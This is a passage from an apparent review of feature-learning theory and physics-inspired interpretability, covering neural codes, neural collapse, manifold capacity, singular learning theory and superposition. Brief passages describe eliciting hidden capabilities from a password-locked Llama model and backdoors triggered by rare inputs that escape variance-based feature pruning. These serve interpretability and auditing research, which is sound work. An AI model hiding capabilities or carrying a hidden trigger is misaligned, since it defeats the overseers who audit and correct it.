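If we also centre the kernel by replacing A with Ã, the two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues up to a factor of N/P. If v is an eigenvector of ÃᵀÃ with nonzero eigenvalue μ, multiplying ÃᵀÃv = μv by Ã gives ÃÃᵀ(Ãv) = μ(Ãv), so μ is also an eigenvalue of ÃÃᵀ. Any measure that depends only on the relative sizes of the nonzero eigenvalues, such as the number of directions in which the activity varies, is therefore the same for both matrices.

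### Localised and distributed codes

The two matrices differ in the information they give about single neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the inputs are pictures of cats or dogs, either bright or dark, with all four combinations equally common. Let c be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and b be +1 for bright pictures and −1 for dark ones. In a localised code, the neurons' activations are 2c and b, so each neuron depends on one property. In a distributed code, the activations are (2c + b)/√2 and (2c − b)/√2, so each neuron depends on both.

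The kernel between two pictures is (4cc′ + bb′)/2 for both codes, but their activity covariances differ. The localised code has a diagonal covariance matrix with entries 4 and 1. The distributed code's matrix has the same eigenvalues, 4 and 1, but its diagonal entries are both 2.5 and its off-diagonal entries are 1.5.

Even Γ can be the same for a localised and a distributed code. If the localised neurons are c and b, and the distributed ones are (c + b)/√2 and (c − b)/√2, the covariance is the identity matrix in both cases. Telling the codes apart then requires the activations themselves, which are ±1 for a localised neuron and √2, 0 or −√2 for a distributed one. A readout can compute the same output from either code with weights of the same total squared size, so the choice of code has no effect on test error.

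### The distance between two classes

One simple property of a hidden layer is the distance it puts between two classes. Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025) calculated this distance in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* for a Bayesian network with one hidden layer, in standard scaling and the proportional limit. The average prediction of such a network is the same as that of regression with the infinite-width kernel K₀ multiplied by a single factor q, so it gives no sign that the hidden layer has learned anything.

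With labels of ±1 and equally large classes, the squared distance between the two mean activation vectors is

D² = (4N/P²) yᵀKy.

For activation functions with mean zero, such as the error function, the average hidden kernel after training is

⟨K⟩ = K₀ − (q/N) K₀MK₀ + ffᵀ/(qN), with M = (qK₀ + T·I)⁻¹ and f = qK₀My.

Here f is the list of average outputs on the training inputs. The data change each entry of the kernel by only about 1/N, which vanishes in a wide network. But D² adds up about P² of these changes, and the changes in the last term tend to have the same sign as the product of the two labels, so they accumulate instead of cancelling:

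⟨D²⟩ = (4N/P²) yᵀK₀y − (4q/P²) yᵀK₀MK₀y + (f₊ − f₋)²/q

where f₊ and f₋ are the average outputs for the two classes. The first term is the distance before training. The second is small on the datasets that Corti and colleagues used, so most of the effect of training is in the third.

As the temperature T falls, this third term can rise and then fall again. The outputs approach the labels, which increases f₊ − f₋. But labels that are hard to fit with K₀ also increase q, which is in the denominator. For example, suppose N = P, a tenth of the eigenvalues of K₀ are 9.5, and the rest are 0.05. Let 80% of the labels' squared length lie along the large eigenvalues. For random labels the share would be about 10%. The equation for q then gives these values of the third term:

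| Temperature T | Structured labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| close to 0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

At T = 0.1, the network has fitted most of the easy part of the structured labels, and q is only 1.1. Fitting the rest raises q to 2.0 and brings the classes closer together again. Random labels have almost no easy part, so the classes keep separating as the network memorises the labels.

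Corti and colleagues found the same pattern when they evaluated their formula for an erf network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars. The distance peaked at an intermediate temperature, and randomising the labels almost removed the peak. The peak was larger at higher P/N and disappeared in the infinite-width limit. Other two-class divisions of CIFAR-10 and MNIST gave similar curves, but the peak was weak when the CIFAR-10 classes were split by even and odd class number, which has no visual meaning.

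These curves are theoretical predictions, not measurements on sampled networks, but they resemble a result from ordinary training. In 2024, Ciceri and colleagues reported that gradient descent first moves the two classes apart, then brings them closer together while the network learns the hardest examples. Corti and colleagues suggest that lowering the temperature at equilibrium corresponds to training for longer.

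### Correlated weights under a rescaled kernel

The same calculation gives the covariance of the first-layer weights. For a linear network with prior variance one, the average of WᵀW/N is

I − (q/(Nd)) XᵀMX + (q/(Nd)) bbᵀ, with b = Σₚ (My)ₚ xₚ,

where the rows of X are the training inputs. The last term enlarges the weights along the direction b, which depends on the labels. For a nonlinear network, the corresponding terms also contain averages of the activation function's derivatives.

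Corti and colleagues evaluated these terms for an erf network with 1,500 CIFAR-10 images, again divided into even and odd classes, at T = 0.001. The 25 entries they picked at random grew almost linearly with P/N. At P/N = 2, the corrections were no longer negligible compared with the infinite-width covariance, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The kernel qK₀ gives the right average predictions but describes the hidden layer wrongly. If D² in the example above were calculated from it, the classes would keep moving apart as T fell from 1 to zero. A description can therefore be sufficient for test error without capturing what the hidden layer has learned. Simon and colleagues want a theory to describe hidden representations and final weights as well as training. The factor q is still useful here because it appears in the formulas for both the distance and the weights.

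### Analog, redundant and sparse codes

The distance between class means depends only on the kernel, so we can't use it to identify which neurons separate the classes. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, derived the distribution of single neurons and defined a neuron's code as the set of classes that activate it.

The networks are Bayesian, with mean-field scaling and a temperature close to zero, and N and P grow together. The prior variance of the readout weights shrinks as P grows, since the weights would otherwise become large and undo the effect of the scaling. The resulting code depends on the activation function.

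| Activation function | Coding scheme | Responses of the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Analog | Every neuron responds to all classes, with different strengths |
| Sigmoidal | Redundant | Large groups of neurons respond to the same set of classes |
| ReLU | Sparse | A few neurons respond to particular classes, and the rest depend little on the task |

They tested this on a task with three classes and random, mutually orthogonal inputs. In a sigmoidal network with 500 neurons and 500 examples, most neurons responded to two of the three classes, and a small group responded to all three. The codes also depended on the target values. With a target of 1 for the correct class and 0.1 for the others, the network used all six codes with one or two active classes. Raising the lower target to 0.5 removed the three single-class codes and added the code for all three classes. Above a critical temperature,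 the coding scheme disappeared.

In the ReLU network, three neurons produce most of the output, one for each class. Their activations and readout weights are both of order √N, or about 22 for 500 neurons. The product of a neuron's activation and readout weight, divided by N, is of order one, so a single neuron can produce the output for a whole class.

The prior helps to explain why sigmoidal networks don't form sparse codes. A sigmoidal activation is never larger than one, so if n neurons contribute to an output, each needs a readout weight of about N/n. The total penalty on these weights is proportional to N²/n, so it is smallest when many neurons contribute. In a ReLU network, a neuron can have both a large activation and a large readout weight, so the minimum penalty hardly depends on n. A sparse code is therefore possible, but this doesn't explain why it is more probable than the alternatives.

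Neurons in the last hidden layer of the nonlinear networks also kept their codes throughout sampling. Exchanging the roles of two neurons would give an equally good network, but a high barrier separates the two arrangements. Physicists call this symmetry breaking. In a sigmoidal network with two hidden layers, neurons in the first layer did exchange codes, but the overall set of codes stayed the same.

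The learned codes improved test error only a little. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky trained networks with 100 neurons on 100 MNIST images of the digits 0, 1 and 2. All three types of network had lower errors than the infinite-width Gaussian process. In the linear network, the average prediction matched the Gaussian process's exactly, so the whole improvement came from a smaller variance between sampled networks. Smaller variance also accounted for most of the improvement in the nonlinear networks. On three CIFAR-10 classes, again with 100 examples, a sigmoidal network had a clear redundant code on the training images but not on the test images, where its error was high. A clear code on the training set is therefore not evidence of good generalisation.

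The codes also appeared in training without noise. However, van Meegen and Sompolinsky think the codes require weight decay that depends on the size of the dataset, which is uncommon in practice.

### Neural collapse

A related geometry appears in networks trained by ordinary methods. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied image classifiers that continued training after they had fitted nearly every training label. For equally large classes, the activity covariance is the sum of two parts:

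Γ = Γ_within + Γ_between.

Γ_within measures how activations vary around their own class mean, and Γ_between measures how the class means vary around the overall mean. With two classes, the diagonal entries of Γ_between add up to D²/4.

Papyan and colleagues observed four changes in the last hidden layer, which they called neural collapse:

- Γ_within became negligible compared with Γ_between, so that all training images of a class had nearly the same activations.
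- The centred class means approached equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. For C classes, the cosine of each angle approaches −1/(C − 1), which is about 96 degrees for ten classes.
- The readout weights for each class became proportional to its centred mean.
- The network's decision approached a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest mean.

The last two follow from the first two if the readout is optimal for the activations. After complete collapse, Γ has C − 1 equal nonzero eigenvalues, and the rest are zero.

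The collapsed geometry doesn't determine a neural code, because rotating all the activations together preserves their distances and angles. A coding scheme is more specific, since only permuting the neurons leaves it unchanged. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky found that the mean activations in their sigmoidal and ReLU networks had the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse, but individual neurons still varied around these means.

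Papyan and colleagues observed collapse in three network architectures, each trained on seven datasets. They argued that it improves generalisation, but their accuracy figures are mixed. Between the first epoch with almost no training errors and the end of training, test accuracy rose by an average of 0.50 percentage points over the 21 combinations of architecture and dataset. On ImageNet, it rose from 47.26% to 50.12% for a VGG network, but fell from 65.41% to 64.45% for a ResNet and from 65.04% to 62.38% for a DenseNet.

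### Manifold capacity

Collapse is an extreme case in which the activations for each class shrink to a point. More often, they form a cloud, which neuroscientists call a manifold. Manifold capacity measures how easily a linear readout can separate these clouds.

Each of C classes forms a cloud of points in the space of N activations. To measure the capacity, we project the clouds onto n random directions and label each whole cloud +1 or −1 at random. The capacity is roughly C divided by the smallest n for which a flat boundary through the origin can usually separate the two groups. A higher capacity means the readout needs fewer dimensions to separate the same number of classes.

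The theory relates capacity to an effective radius r and an effective dimension k:

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/r²)/k.

The radius r is the spread of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and the dimension k is the number of directions in which the cloud varies. Both are averages over the points that determine where a separating boundary can go, so points deep inside a cloud have no influence. With r = 1 and k = 10, the capacity is 0.2, and separating ten classes takes about 50 dimensions. Halving r reduces this to 20, and halving k instead reduces it to 25. The approximation fails for very small clouds because it grows without limit as r goes to zero at fixed k, while the capacity for single points is two.

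Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, used capacity to compare networks ranging from the lazy regime to strong feature learning, which they call rich. They varied the strength of feature learning by changing the output scale. Capacity increased more during training when feature learning was stronger, both in two-layer networks on synthetic clouds and in two convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10. In the two-layer networks, capacity distinguished these strengths of feature learning better than the size of the weight changes or the alignment of the kernel with the labels did.

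### Different kinds of rich learning

The radius and dimension distinguish networks that would all count as rich. In two-layer networks, moderately strong feature learning reduced both. Still stronger feature learning reduced the dimension further but increased the radius again. This combination can raise the capacity. For example, when the radius r rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and the dimension k falls from 10 to 5, the capacity rises from 0.50 to 0.61.

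The change in capacity during training also depends on the initial representation. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, on standard neuroscience tasks such as perceptual decisions. Networks with low-rank initial weights gained more capacity than those with high-rank weights, but only because they started lower. Both kinds of network ended with about the same capacity, but the low-rank ones had a larger radius and a smaller dimension. Someone who measured only how much the networks had changed would conclude that the low-rank ones had learned more features, although their final classes were no easier to separate.

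Class geometry can also keep changing after accuracy has almost stopped changing. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the class clouds first shrank, then became more aligned with one another, and later moved apart. In the last stage, the alignment between their centres fell further. Training and test accuracy levelled off early in this process.

### Which measures predict generalisation

Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tested whether neural collapse causes good generalisation by encouraging or preventing collapse and measuring the effect. They used grokking because it clearly separates memorisation from generalisation in time. Collapse appeared near the onset of generalisation, but encouraging or preventing it did not change how well the networks generalised.

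Relative flatness, a measure of how little the loss rises when the weights change, predicted generalisation more consistently than collapse did. When Han and colleagues pushed networks away from flat solutions, the networks generalised later, even on tasks that don't usually show grokking. They also proved that collapse leads to relative flatness under certain assumptions, which would explain why the two often occur together. These results are good evidence that collapse accompanies generalisation but isn't necessary for it. Han and colleagues describe flatness as potentially necessary.

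Capacity is more closely related to accuracy. Chou and colleagues proved that in a two-layer network with a fixed random readout, taking one gradient step with a larger learning rate gives a higher capacity, and that test accuracy after this step increases with capacity. The theorem covers only the first step, in the limit where N, d and P grow together. In their experiments, they computed capacity from activations on test images, grouped by true class. The same images and labels can be used to measure test accuracy directly, so capacity is more useful for explaining test error than for predicting it.

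Low dimension also often accompanies generalisation. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025), networks learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, from continuous inputs with one region missing from the training data. Networks with small initial weights learned low-dimensional representations and generalised to the missing region, while lazy networks, which had larger initial weights, had high-dimensional representations and did not generalise to it. The size of the initial weights affected both dimension and generalisation, so this comparison doesn't show that one caused the other.

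A geometry that suits one set of classes can be bad for another. Chou and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted a new linear readout to their last hidden layer to classify images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Moderately strong feature learning improved accuracy on the new classes, but very strong feature learning greatly reduced it, without a similar drop on CIFAR-10. Capacity measured on the CIFAR-100 images fell too. In the VGG network the clouds for the new classes became wider, and in the ResNet they gained dimensions.

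## Use in interpretability research

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a trained network's behaviour by finding the features it computes and the circuits, or groups of connected components, that combine them. They often look for features in single neurons or use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. In July 2026, the AI safety organisation Principles of Intelligence announced a research group called PIRAMID that starts from aggregate statistics instead. Its theory team, led by Dmitry Vaintrob, regards these statistics as "the correct level of abstraction". The team considers individual weights too irregular to reason about directly, and thinks the loss and benchmark scores hide the structure that an explanation needs.

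One argument for this view is that a network's weights depend partly on chance, through the initial values and the random choice of data. Any interpretation treats some of the network as signal and the rest as noise, and statistical physics has methods for justifying that division.

### Results and plans of the PIRAMID group

PIRAMID proposes using mean-field theory to describe what a network has learned, in terms of covariances between neurons or between weights. Its main theoretical result so far is Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem on learnability across widths, which is about the functions networks compute more than their features. The group has also used the tangent kernel to look for features in trained networks. The parts of the programme that would describe hidden layers directly are still at the planning stage.

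Most existing theories describe feature learning through kernels, which can be identical for a localised and a distributed code. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky's coding schemes are an exception because they describe the responses of single neurons. A planned mean-field theory would include variables for the covariances between neurons and the degree to which a few neurons carry a representation. PIRAMID proposes to train networks on known Boolean circuits, then try to recover the logic gates and their connections from the trained model.

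Another plan is to predict the error at individual test points. Suppose the target is a random function with covariance K, where K(x, x) = 1, and there is one noise-free training example. At a test input with similarity c to that example, the expected squared error is 1 − c², which is 0.19 for c = 0.9 and 0.75 for c = 0.5. If two test inputs each have similarity 0.5 to the training example and 0.9 to each other, their errors have a correlation of (0.9 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.87, so regression tends to make similar errors on both. The usual learning-curve formula averages over such patterns. PIRAMID reports progress on predicting them for networks with frozen hidden neurons and proposes extending the theory to kernels that change during training.

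The group also wants to detect features before they affect behaviour. Silent alignment, in which a kernel aligns with the target while the loss is still high, suggests that early signals can exist. In July the theory team aimed to produce a complete case study within a few months, in which a statistic from theory predicts a change in generalisation or capability in a realistic network. This would test the group's central claim much more directly than its results so far.

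### Features from the tangent kernel

For a trained network with one output, the tangent kernel on P inputs is a P × P matrix. Each of its eigenvectors assigns a number to every input, as a feature does, although no small group of neurons has to compute these numbers. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested whether the leading eigenvectors match features that one can specify independently.

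The simplest test was addition modulo 29, which a network with 512 hidden neurons and a squared activation function learned from 70% of the 841 pairs of numbers. The known features are waves in the first number, the second number, their sum and their difference. Each of these four families contains 28 waves, a sine and a cosine at each of 14 frequencies. The kernel had two separate blocks of 56 large eigenvalues each, which matches the number of waves in two families.

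Lin measured the overlap between a block and a family of waves on a scale where a perfect match scores 28 and a random block scores about 1.8. The first block scored 27.54 with the waves in the first number, and the second scored 26.53 with the waves in the sum, which the network needs for the answer.

Only the second block is evidence of feature learning, because the first exists before training. The first layer's part of the kernel contains the factor x·x′, which is zero unless the two pairs share a number. The eigenvectors are again waves because modular addition has shift symmetry. The second block's overlap with the sum waves was small at first and grew fastest near the onset of grokking. Lin found similar alignment in a one-layer transformer, which used only two frequencies.

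Lin ran a more realistic test on Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 270 million weights, using 1,024 short passages from a collection of simple stories. The features were grammatical properties of the word the model would predict next, such as whether it was a noun. Storing all the required derivatives is impractical, since even a smaller example with 100 million weights, 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs would need 40,000 gigabytes. Lin instead used an iterative method that never stores them all, and computed 25 leading eigenvectors for one weight matrix in each of the model's 18 layers.

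For comparison, Lin used the 25 leading principal components of each layer's activations, which are the directions of greatest variance. Lin chose the best direction for each grammatical feature on half of the passages and scored it on the other half. The score is the probability that a passage with the feature ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Property of the next word | Tangent kernel | Principal components |
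|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Determiner | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |
| Average of all 14 properties | 0.888 | 0.854 |

The tangent kernel did better on 13 of the 14 properties, though usually by a small margin. The comparison may also favour it, because all the properties concern the model's next prediction and the kernel consists of derivatives of that prediction. Lin did not compare it with a sparse autoencoder, which would probably need far more text to train.

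These results are correlations, and a direction that correlates with a feature may play no part in the computation. PIRAMID has since addressed this for modular addition. Each eigenvector corresponds to a direction in weight space, and removing the directions for the sum waves reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of random directions.

First derivatives may also be insufficient. The group's Causal Perturbative Elicitation method uses fewer than 64 prompts to search for larger weight changes that strongly affect a model. It recovered 85% of the performance that a 70-billion-weight Llama model otherwise showed only when given a password. This result is more practical and comes from a much larger model, but it gives little support to the claim about aggregate statistics.

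### The volume of nearby solutions

Researchers at Timaeus, another AI safety organisation, use a different theory to study trained networks. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how much the weights can vary without making the fit much worse. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the trained network's. For small ε, and up to logarithmic factors,

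V(ε) ∼ ε^λ,

where λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss rises quadratically along a direction, the weights can move by about √ε, so that direction adds ½ to λ. A direction along which the loss rises as the fourth power adds ¼, and a direction with no effect adds nothing. For two weights u and v with loss (u + v)², λ is ½, because only their sum matters. The coefficient is thus a count of the directions that the data constrain.

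The coefficient also affects which solution a Bayesian network prefers. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give the approximate negative log probability of the region around a solution, apart from a constant shared by all solutions, as

Pℓ + λ log P,

where ℓ is the solution's average loss per example. Suppose a simple solution has a loss that is 0.01 higher than a complex one's, but a λ that is lower by 10. The posterior prefers the simple solution until P reaches about 9,100, when the better fit outweighs the extra complexity. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simple solution could be one its designers did not intend. They acknowledge that ordinary training does not necessarily find the weights that the posterior favours.

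To estimate λ, one samples weights from a local posterior,

p(θ) ∝ exp(−τL(θ) − γ|θ − θ*|²/2),

where θ* are the trained weights, γ keeps the samples near them, and L is now the average loss per example. If the loss is quadratic and γ is small, each constrained direction raises the average loss by 1/(2τ). Multiplying the total increase by τ therefore gives λ.

### Susceptibilities

A magnet's magnetization m fluctuates, and a weak external field shifts its mean. The shift per unit of field is proportional to the variance of m, so one can predict the response from these fluctuations without applying a field. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to small language models, where a change in the data replaces the field.

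Suppose the data change slightly, for example by including more computer code, so that the loss becomes L + hΔL. For any quantity φ, differentiating its average under the local posterior gives

d⟨φ⟩/dh = −τ(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩).

The bracket is a covariance, and the susceptibility is its negative. Baker and colleagues let φ measure the increase in loss when only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, vary. The susceptibility then indicates how that component would respond to the change in the data. In practice, the quantity they compute is not quite an ordinary covariance, because they vary all the weights when computing ⟨ΔL⟩.

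*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the sampling needs to depend on the loss. Setting τ to zero removes the loss's influence and leaves a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights. The susceptibilities of the 32 components studied then became very similar, which made the components harder to tell apart. Including the loss therefore provides information that random noise in the weights does not. *Patterning* (2026) uses the learning coefficient to describe a network's structure and susceptibilities to relate that structure to the training data.

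### A test against a known circuit

These measurements are hard to judge without already knowing what each component does. Later in 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun tested them in a case where this was known, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, chooses the next closing bracket in a nested sequence.

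They first used interventions to identify 26 of the model's 144 components as a circuit for this task. Removing the activation directions that encoded the open brackets reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left it near 60%. They then measured the local geometry of every component at 154 points in training.

In the fully trained model, removing components with larger learning coefficients tended to have a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text, although Ji and colleagues had not used such text to identify the circuit.

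During training, changes in a component's Fisher trace, which sums the curvature of the loss over all the component's weights, had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its causal effect. The correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when the component's own effect was replaced with the median over all components. The trace therefore mostly follows a trend across the whole model and is a poor guide to when a particular component acquires its role. The curvature with respect to the size of a component's output had a much higher correlation, 0.97, but this is less surprising because removing a component amounts to reducing its output to zero.

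Measuring attention heads individually also missed roles they shared. The eight heads in the first layer had small individual effects but a large joint effect. During training, the sum of their Fisher traces followed the sum of their individual effects, but not their joint effect.

Ji and colleagues also found that the usual sampling method, under standard settings, moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples were not really local. When the samples were held close enough to preserve the predictions, only the Gaussian term was left. When they designed samples that stayed local, a quadratic approximation to the loss typically accounted for all but about 0.03% of the estimate. In this model, a local learning coefficient therefore contains little information beyond ordinary curvature. Ji and colleagues tested learning coefficients rather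 than susceptibilities, but both methods sample from a local posterior, so susceptibilities need the same check.

### More features than neurons

A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction in activation space and only a few features are active at a time. This is called superposition. With N neurons and random directions of length one, the inner product of two directions has a typical size of 1/√N. If k other features are active with strength one, they add noise of variance k/N to the readout of a given feature. A mean-field treatment can replace these small contributions with one Gaussian noise term.

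The number of features active at once limits a layer much more than the total number of features does. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and represents 100,000 features. With 10 features active, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and a detection threshold of 0.5 gives an average of 0.03 false detections across all the features. With 100 active, the standard deviation rises to 0.32, and the same threshold gives about 5,700 false detections.

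The activity covariance reveals almost nothing about these features. If the features are independent and equally common, the covariance is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, with eigenvalues between about 0.81 and 1.21 times their average. It also has at most 1,000 eigenvectors, too few to match 100,000 features one to one. To describe superposition, PIRAMID's candidate objects will have to include more than covariances.

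The usual infinite-width limit removes superposition because the number of neurons, N, grows while the number of features in the task stays fixed. To keep superposition, a theory has to let the number of features grow at least as fast as N. The noise then stays constant if the number of active features grows in proportion to N.

A PIRAMID post connects mean-field theory with computation in superposition, though the group says field theories of learning do not yet integrate superposition well. This gap matters for realistic models. The group cites estimates that one layer of width d can compute with around d² sparse features, up to logarithmic factors, or roughly 1 to 17 million features for widths between 1,024 and 4,096.

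### Renormalisation and rare events

No one can inspect millions of features individually, so an interpretability tool has to ignore some of them. Renormalisation is a set of methods from physics for deciding which details to ignore. In a magnet, physicists can group neighbouring units into blocks, replace each block by its average, and work out how the blocks influence one another. After many repetitions, only a few of the original details still affect the magnet's large-scale behaviour.

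*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* proposes doing the same with features. The user would choose a way to order features from coarse to fine, a cutoff, and a quantity to preserve, such as the result of a test for dangerous behaviour. The method would return a smaller set of features and a bound on the influence of the rest. The ordering could be based on kernel eigenvalues or on the size of a sparse autoencoder's catalogue, since a single "scientist" feature in a small catalogue can split into features for Einstein and Turing in a larger one.

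The essential requirement is separation of scales, which means that once the coarse features are fixed, changes in the fine ones must not alter the chosen quantity by more than a stated tolerance. Ranking directions by their variance does not guarantee this. Suppose a direction has the value zero on almost every input but 100 on one in a million. Its variance is 0.01, so a cutoff of one would discard it, yet it could determine the output on that input. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a rare trigger sets off, could work this way.

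The proposal is meant to cover such cases, because its bound should also hold for rare and potentially catastrophic changes in the discarded features. For a linear readout, this would require a limit on the size of the discarded part for every input, which a variance does not provide. The proposal describes a probabilistic bound as the realistic goal and a strict one as the ideal. The first guarantees are expected to apply to toy models.

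Sceptics also doubt that neural networks have a natural equivalent of distance. In many physical systems, only nearby parts interact strongly, whereas a transformer can connect words that are far apart in a text. Supporters reply that physicists can also renormalise systems with long-range interactions. The proposal doesn't claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense, and it leaves the right scale to be discovered.

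### Learning mechanics and its critics

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues gave the name "learning mechanics" to the emerging theory of training. They compare it to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. Learning mechanics could explain how circuits form and make the assumptions of interpretability precise, for instance that features correspond to directions or that few of them are active at once. Interpretability in turn provides phenomena for the theory to explain, such as the waves that networks use for modular addition.

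Learning mechanics favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over worst-case bounds, and Simon and colleagues expect it to fail for some small or specially constructed networks. This limitation is reasonable for a theory of ordinary training, but it matters to an auditor looking for a deliberately planted backdoor, because a network with such a backdoor is specially constructed. Critics add that the theory is not designed to work out the algorithm inside any particular network. Simon and colleagues agree that it cannot answer questions about meaning on its own, so they want it to support interpretability, not replace it.

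Critics also say that the theory has had little connection to frontier language models. They say it has mostly explained known results after the fact, and that engineers who train large models seldom use it. The main exception is the transfer of learning rates from small to large networks, and even there simple toy models give much of the same answer. Critics contrast the theory with toy models of superposition, which needed less mathematics and led to sparse autoencoders that at least one leading AI company uses.

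Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of whole language models will take a long time, but say that theories of individual parts are already useful, for example in choosing optimisers and in tracing a model's predictions back to its training data. Most of their examples help people train models rather than explain what a model has learned. Evidence that these theories can explain what language models learn is still limited. The tangent-kernel test used a model with 270 million weights, and the test against a known circuit covered one task in a model with a billion weights.

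Some critics think the missing piece is a theory of data. A network can generalise only if new inputs share some structure with its training data, but much of the theory assumes Gaussian inputs, which have almost none. Others reply that generalisation also depends on how the network learns. Simon and colleagues think theories of both data and learning are necessary, and list a theory of natural data among their open problems. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also want to know how patterns in the data shape a model's internal structure.

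PIRAMID's data team, led by Ari Brill, is studying feature learning with synthetic data. The inputs form branching clusters of very different sizes, and a hierarchy of hidden variables determines the labels. Researchers therefore know which features a network could learn, as they do when a teacher network generates the labels. Linear readouts recovered the hidden variables better from a trained network's activations than from the raw inputs, although the advantage shrank for variables that governed larger parts of a cluster. The team has yet to establish how closely the data resemble natural text or images. It plans, among other checks, to compare the data's kernel spectrum with the power-law spectra of real data.
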